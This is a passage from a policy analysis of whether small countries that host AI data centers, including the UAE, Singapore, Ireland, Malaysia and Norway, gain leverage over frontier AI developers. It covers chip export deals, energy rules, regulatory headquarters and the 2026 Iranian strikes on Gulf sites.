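| UAE | 11 million | 0.34 GW average use (2025) | 1 GW under construction, 5 GW planned (2026) | About 2% (2025) | Amazon, Microsoft, and soon OpenAI |
| Malaysia | 34 million | About 0.5 GW average use (2025) | About 6 GW in supply contracts, including running sites (2025) | 3–5% (2024–25) | ByteDance, Microsoft, Google, Amazon |
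| Singapore | 6 million | 1.4 GW capacity (2024) | At least 0.3 GW more (2024) | 7% (2020) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta |
| Ireland | 5.4 million | 0.8 GW average use (2024) | Few new connections in Dublin before 2028 | 22% (2024) | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Norway | 5.6 million | About 0.2 GW average use (2024) | 0.23 GW at Narvik, with room for 0.29 GW more (2025) | 1–2% (2024) | Microsoft, Google, TikTok |

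Average use is always lower than capacity, so the third column is only a rough guide. The Malaysian and Norwegian figures are the least certain. Malaysia's footprint is large only if companies build what they have contracted for. Its data centers now use about 15 watts per resident, compared with about 150 in Ireland.

Most of this is ordinary cloud capacity, which stores files and runs websites and business software as well as AI models. Stargate UAE and the Narvik site are the clearest cases of large sites that companies planned specifically for AI, though even Stargate UAE seems meant mainly for inference. Egan's argument requires a country to host a large share of an American frontier developer's training, and none of the five countries is known to do so.

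The Emirates could become as dependent on data centers as Ireland is. The National reports that the full Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, or a fifth of the new total. Closing it would leave the country's power plants with far too little demand. The government could still close the campus, but it would have to do so in stages because a sudden cutoff could endanger the grid. Heyes describes how several data centers in Virginia disconnected at once in March 2025, leaving so much surplus power that operators had to cut generation quickly to protect the grid.

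### What the Emirates received

The presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates unveiled a 5-gigawatt data-center campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centers. The two governments reserved the computing capacity for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

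A week later OpenAI announced that the first gigawatt would be Stargate UAE. OpenAI also promised in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the Emirates would become the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide." It's hard to say what this added, since people there could already use ChatGPT. Wide access doesn't require a campus. Estonia, which has about 1.4 million people and no frontier AI cluster, had agreed with OpenAI in February 2025 to bring ChatGPT into its secondary schools.

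Access to chips was more valuable, but it came slowly. Sources told Reuters that the Emirates might be able to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025 (Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*). In November the US government approved up to 35,000 for G42. A gigawatt of computing needs roughly 500,000 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), so the approval covered about 70 megawatts. American companies building in the Emirates applied for their own licenses, so the country could host more than G42's allowance.

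### What Washington required

Among other conditions for this access, the Emirates agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as their own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion a gigawatt, matching the full campus would cost about $220 billion. Because this investment could earn a return, it costs the Emirates much less than a fee of the same size. But it also gives OpenAI and its rivals more capacity elsewhere, which weakens the Emirates' threat to close the campus.

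The Emirates also promised to align their national security rules with Washington's and to stop American technology from reaching other countries. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* committed the two governments to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. The November approval for G42 came with further security and reporting conditions, which the US government mentioned in the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* but had not published as of January 2026. The Middle East Institute complained that companies couldn't plan around such vague requirements.

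Kody McKinley's *Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025) argues that deals like this give the United States leverage over the host. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 gave it a board seat and pushed G42 to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. The license for chips at a Microsoft-run Emirati site restricted which foreigners could enter the building. McKinley wants future contracts to cut a host's computing automatically if the host breaks the rules.

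His argument fits the Emirati case well. The known security duties protect American technology and bind the Emirates or the companies that operate there. Nothing public suggests that the Emirates asked OpenAI to test a model, report an accident or delay a release. They may not have wanted those things, so the record can't show that they would have failed to get them. It shows only that a government in their position used its bargaining power to get chips.

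### Why Washington loosened the rules in 2026

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US export-control agency, moved the Emirates into a group of countries that face fewer restrictions. The Emirati government, G42 and American companies operating there, including Amazon and xAI, no longer needed licenses for advanced AI chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

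Hosting data centers was probably not the main reason the Emirates won this change. The country had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Emirati officials had lobbied for the change for years and got a warmer reception after the war began. They had also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Sheikh Tahnoon had helped arrange a $500 million investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

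Saudi Arabia also had plans for huge data centers, and its company Humain got the same 35,000-chip approval as G42. It didn't get the new status, so plans to host American AI weren't enough. Israel had fought Iran alongside the United States, but it didn't get the status either, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Perhaps Washington wanted an ally that could both host American AI and fight Iran, or perhaps the money mattered more. Three countries are too few to tell which explanation is right.

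G42 will lose its exemption unless it becomes a US company by 10 April 2027, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives the deadline as 6 April. Officials have indicated that American investors would own most of the company. The Emirates would still control the land and the power supply, but the US government could then give orders to the company that built the campus. If President Trump carries out his threat to stop American companies from building abroad, the ban could also apply to G42 as a US company.

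The Emirates can also influence OpenAI through investment, which most small hosts can't. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, wrote in November that OpenAI had signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and that funds from the region were reportedly discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If OpenAI does make a concession to the Emirates, it may be to please an investor, and a poorer country with the same data centers couldn't expect the same treatment.

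### What the Iranian strikes did to the site

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and fire-suppression systems then caused water damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Amazon's cloud services in the Gulf were still disrupted in September.

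In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran had already attacked. An executive at a state AI company told El Colombiano that construction "never stopped".

Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the United Arab Emirates was making major changes to its AI data center plan after Iranian attacks (Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). The first gigawatt would probably go ahead with some extra protection, but the Emirates would spread the other four across the country. Officials were considering air defenses, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, underground buildings, and storage inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

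A dispersed campus suits inference better than training, which is harder to spread across several sites. The new plan would therefore make the Emirates less suitable for training, the one activity that could make a host hard to replace. The plan would also cost more, though nobody has published an estimate.

Iran's strikes also provided evidence of what happens when a host's data centers stop working. Amazon lost service in the Gulf for months, yet no frontier developer has publicly blamed the damage for delaying a model. This is fairly good evidence that a developer can do without a regional cloud site, but little evidence about the effect of losing a training campus, because Iran didn't hit one.

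The war increased the Emirates' dependence on the United States for air defense, intelligence and weapons. Brookings worries that the United States could also become dependent on host governments. If American companies put too much of their AI infrastructure abroad, those governments could use it to influence US decisions in a crisis, and Washington might have to make new commitments to defend the sites. An Emirati leader might well see such commitments as the best reason to build the campus, in which case closing it over a safety report would mean giving up part of the country's protection.

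### Ireland's data centers and its headquarters

Ireland's data centers used 22% of its electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. That is a much larger share than in the Emirates. Ireland has also gotten a frontier developer to change a model's training data, which no Gulf state seems to have done.

In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission went to the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made that commitment permanent. The effect on X was probably modest, since it could still use posts from people outside Europe, but the commission got X to change its training data without a court order.

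Ireland's Data Protection Commission could act against X over Grok because X runs its European business from Dublin. Ireland's data centers played no part, since xAI trained Grok in the United States. Under EU data protection law, a company generally answers first to the regulator in the country where it has its main European office. The same rule makes the commission the lead supervisor of Meta, Google and, since February 2024, OpenAI. OpenAI had no main European office when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, so any national regulator could act against it.

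For Amazon in Luxembourg and Meta in Sweden, regulatory authority depended on where the company had its European headquarters, not where it had data centers. Luxembourg hosts no Amazon cloud region, but Amazon has its European headquarters there, and Luxembourg's regulator fined the company €746 million in 2021. Sweden has hosted a very large Meta data center since 2013, but Meta's lead regulator is still Ireland, where the company has its European headquarters.

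Ireland's position also depends on its EU membership. If Ireland left the EU, X could move its European headquarters to Amsterdam, and a fine in Dublin would threaten only X's Irish business. Companies can make such changes quickly. In 2020, the year Britain left the EU, Google and Facebook began planning to move British users' accounts from their Irish subsidiaries to their American parent companies, while their data centers in Ireland kept running.

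Even inside the EU, Ireland doesn't fully control how it uses its regulatory power. In 2023 its data-protection regulator proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States, but other European regulators overruled it, and it had to fine Meta €1.2 billion. Critics had long suspected that Ireland was reluctant to upset companies that pay so much tax there, a criticism the regulator rejects. Ten companies paid more than half of Ireland's corporation tax in 2024.

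This arrangement will help Ireland less with frontier AI, because the AI Act gives the European Commission sole power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Ireland can still stop a developer from training on personal data, but it can't order a safety evaluation.

Ireland has used data-center hosting to make demands about electricity. Its grid operator stopped accepting most new connections around Dublin, and in December 2025 the energy regulator set terms for new sites nationwide. A new data center must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to cover its full demand. After about six years, it must also match 80% of its yearly use with new Irish renewable power. Companies still want to build in Ireland despite the expense, which shows that a host with something scarce to offer can set expensive terms, though part of what Ireland offers is market access.

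### Singapore's pause

Singapore went further than Ireland and stopped approving new data centers in 2019. It had little land and generated almost all its electricity from imported gas, and data centers were using about 7% of that electricity by 2020.

Singapore lifted its pause on new data centers in January 2022 and later that year invited companies to compete for at least 60 megawatts of capacity. Applicants had to keep their power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data center's total electricity use to the electricity that reaches its computers, at 1.3 or below. A site with 10 megawatts of computers could therefore use at most 3 more for cooling and everything else. Singapore also judged how much each project would reduce carbon emissions, strengthen the country's international connections and help its economy.

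Singapore received more than 20 data-center proposals. In July 2023 it chose Microsoft, the American data-center company Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between the Australian company AirTrunk and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Together they received about 80 megawatts. Because capacity was scarce, Singapore could choose which companies to host despite its small size, and it chose both American and Chinese ones.

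Singapore's competition for data-center sites got it cleaner and more efficient buildings. The government didn't require model testing or incident reports, so nobody knows how the companies would have reacted to such conditions. They might well have accepted a low-cost safety requirement, since more than 20 applicants had already entered a difficult competition. But each site was roughly 20 megawatts, which a frontier developer could easily replace. A company that found the terms too expensive could also build in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait.

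Many companies built in Johor, Malaysia, instead. By 2025, data centers in Malaysia had contracts for about 6 gigawatts of power, roughly 75 times what Singapore had awarded in 2023. Not all of that demand came from companies Singapore had turned away, but Singapore's pause on new data centers was an important reason for Johor's growth. Singapore could control who built on its own land, but it had very little power to stop companies from building elsewhere.

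Singapore has obtained some cooperation on safety by other means. In late 2024 its media regulator organized a test in which people from nine Asian countries tried to make four AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, produce biased answers. Anthropic took part though it had no data center of its own in Singapore. The test was useful to Anthropic too, because developers know less about how their models behave in Asian languages. As in the Emirates, investment could also help secure cooperation. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign fund, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026.

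Singapore has since become more willing to build. In 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts of additional data-center capacity, and it later opened a second competition that required companies to get half their power from approved green sources. It could ask for safety commitments in the next round without giving up much, but if it asked for too much, companies could build in Johor instead.

### Malaysia and Norway

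Johor also found that it could be selective. In 2024, a state committee rejected nearly a third of the data-center applications it reviewed in its first months, largely over concerns about water and power. Malaysia raised electricity prices for large data centers the following year. Companies kept coming, which suggests that Malaysia had been asking too little for its sites.

Malaysia's one public confrontation with a frontier developer over a model was its 12-day block on Grok. Its leverage there came from access to Malaysian users, not from hosting. It may have more hosting leverage over Chinese developers than over OpenAI, because US export controls limit the chips Chinese developers can use at home and leave them with much worse alternatives. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on rented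 Nvidia chips.

But the US government holds much of that leverage. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would use Huawei chips in a national AI project, but her office withdrew the statement within a day. In July, under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips. If Malaysia asked ByteDance for incident reports in return for a site, the US government could still decide whether the site got chips under its licensing rule of November 2026.

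Norway and OpenAI depended little on each other. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a 230-megawatt site at Narvik, in the far north, where hydropower is cheap and cold air reduces the cost of cooling. Norwegian start-ups and researchers were to have priority access to some of the computing capacity. OpenAI, which had other places to build, later withdrew, and Microsoft took over the capacity within months.

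Norway doesn't urgently need data-center money because it has a sovereign wealth fund worth about $2 trillion, so it could afford to close a site more easily than almost any other country. But the 230 megawatts at stake in Norway is only about 2% of the 10 gigawatts OpenAI says it has secured in the United States, so losing it wouldn't hurt the company much.

Like Ireland, Norway has had more success through the European market. It isn't in the EU, but it applies EU data protection law. In 2023 its regulator banned Meta from using Norwegians' behavior to target advertising, then fined the company about $100,000 a day for continuing. Meta could easily afford the fine, and Norway, with 5.6 million people, could not have won the dispute alone. A few months later, European regulators extended the ban to the whole EU, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and Meta introduced a paid version without targeted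 advertising.

### What the hosts asked for

| Host | What it asked for as a host | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Chips, models, a new industry to replace oil | Chip access, Stargate UAE, agreements with OpenAI |
| Ireland | Generation or storage, new renewable power | Binding rules for new sites |
| Singapore | Efficiency, lower emissions, better connections, economic benefits | Four selected projects on those terms |
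| Malaysia | Investment, jobs, higher electricity payments, less pressure on water | Rapid growth, with some applications refused |
| Norway | Jobs, investment, computing for local firms and researchers | A promise from OpenAI, then Microsoft as tenant |

None of the five countries is publicly known to have required a safety commitment about a frontier model as a condition of hosting, so the table is better evidence of what governments want from data centers than of what they could get. Energy and water matter to voters near the site, and energy ministries often run the negotiations. A government that wanted incident reports would have to bring its AI officials into those negotiations.

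The Irish rules also show that hosts can impose costly terms. Building a power plant is likely to cost a company more than writing reports, so if developers cared only about the cost of compliance, the rules would suggest that a host could get a modest reporting duty. But reports can reveal secrets and lead to penalties in other countries, so a company may resist them more than the cost of writing them would suggest.

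### Which features matter most

Small countries have been most successful at influencing technology companies through membership of a larger market. Ireland changed what data X could use for AI training, and Norway started a process that changed Meta's business across Europe. Neither result depended on hosting. But membership requires a small state to share its authority. Ireland can't promise a developer that the rest of Europe won't intervene, and it can't take the lead on frontier models under the AI Act.

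Hosting a large share of one developer's training should give a country more leverage than hosting a large total capacity, but none of these countries can test that yet. Even if OpenAI used a finished Stargate UAE entirely for training, the site's 1 gigawatt would be only a sixth of the 6 gigawatts in Walker's figures for OpenAI's training in 2027, and the first 200 megawatts would be about 3%. Losing a sixth of its training capacity would hurt OpenAI, particularly in the middle of a large training run, so the full gigawatt could give the Emirates some leverage if OpenAI used all of it for training.

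How quickly a developer can replace a site matters only if the site is large enough that losing it would hurt the developer. A 20-megawatt site in Singapore is too small. For a gigawatt site, the host's main advantage is the time the developer would need to replace it. Spreading the Abu Dhabi campus across several sites wouldn't remove that advantage, since the same government would control them all, but it would let the developer replace them more easily, a few at a time.

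These hosts depend less on their tenants than on their tenants' governments. The Emirates and Norway are rich enough to lose a data center, and Singapore and Johor have had more applicants than they wanted. But the Emirates can't as easily replace American chips or air defense. They would be in a stronger position if they asked for something Washington also wanted, such as tighter protection for model weights or quick reporting of escaped AI agents. Demanding that OpenAI delay a model until Emirati officials approved it would put their access to the chips, and perhaps the air defense, at risk.
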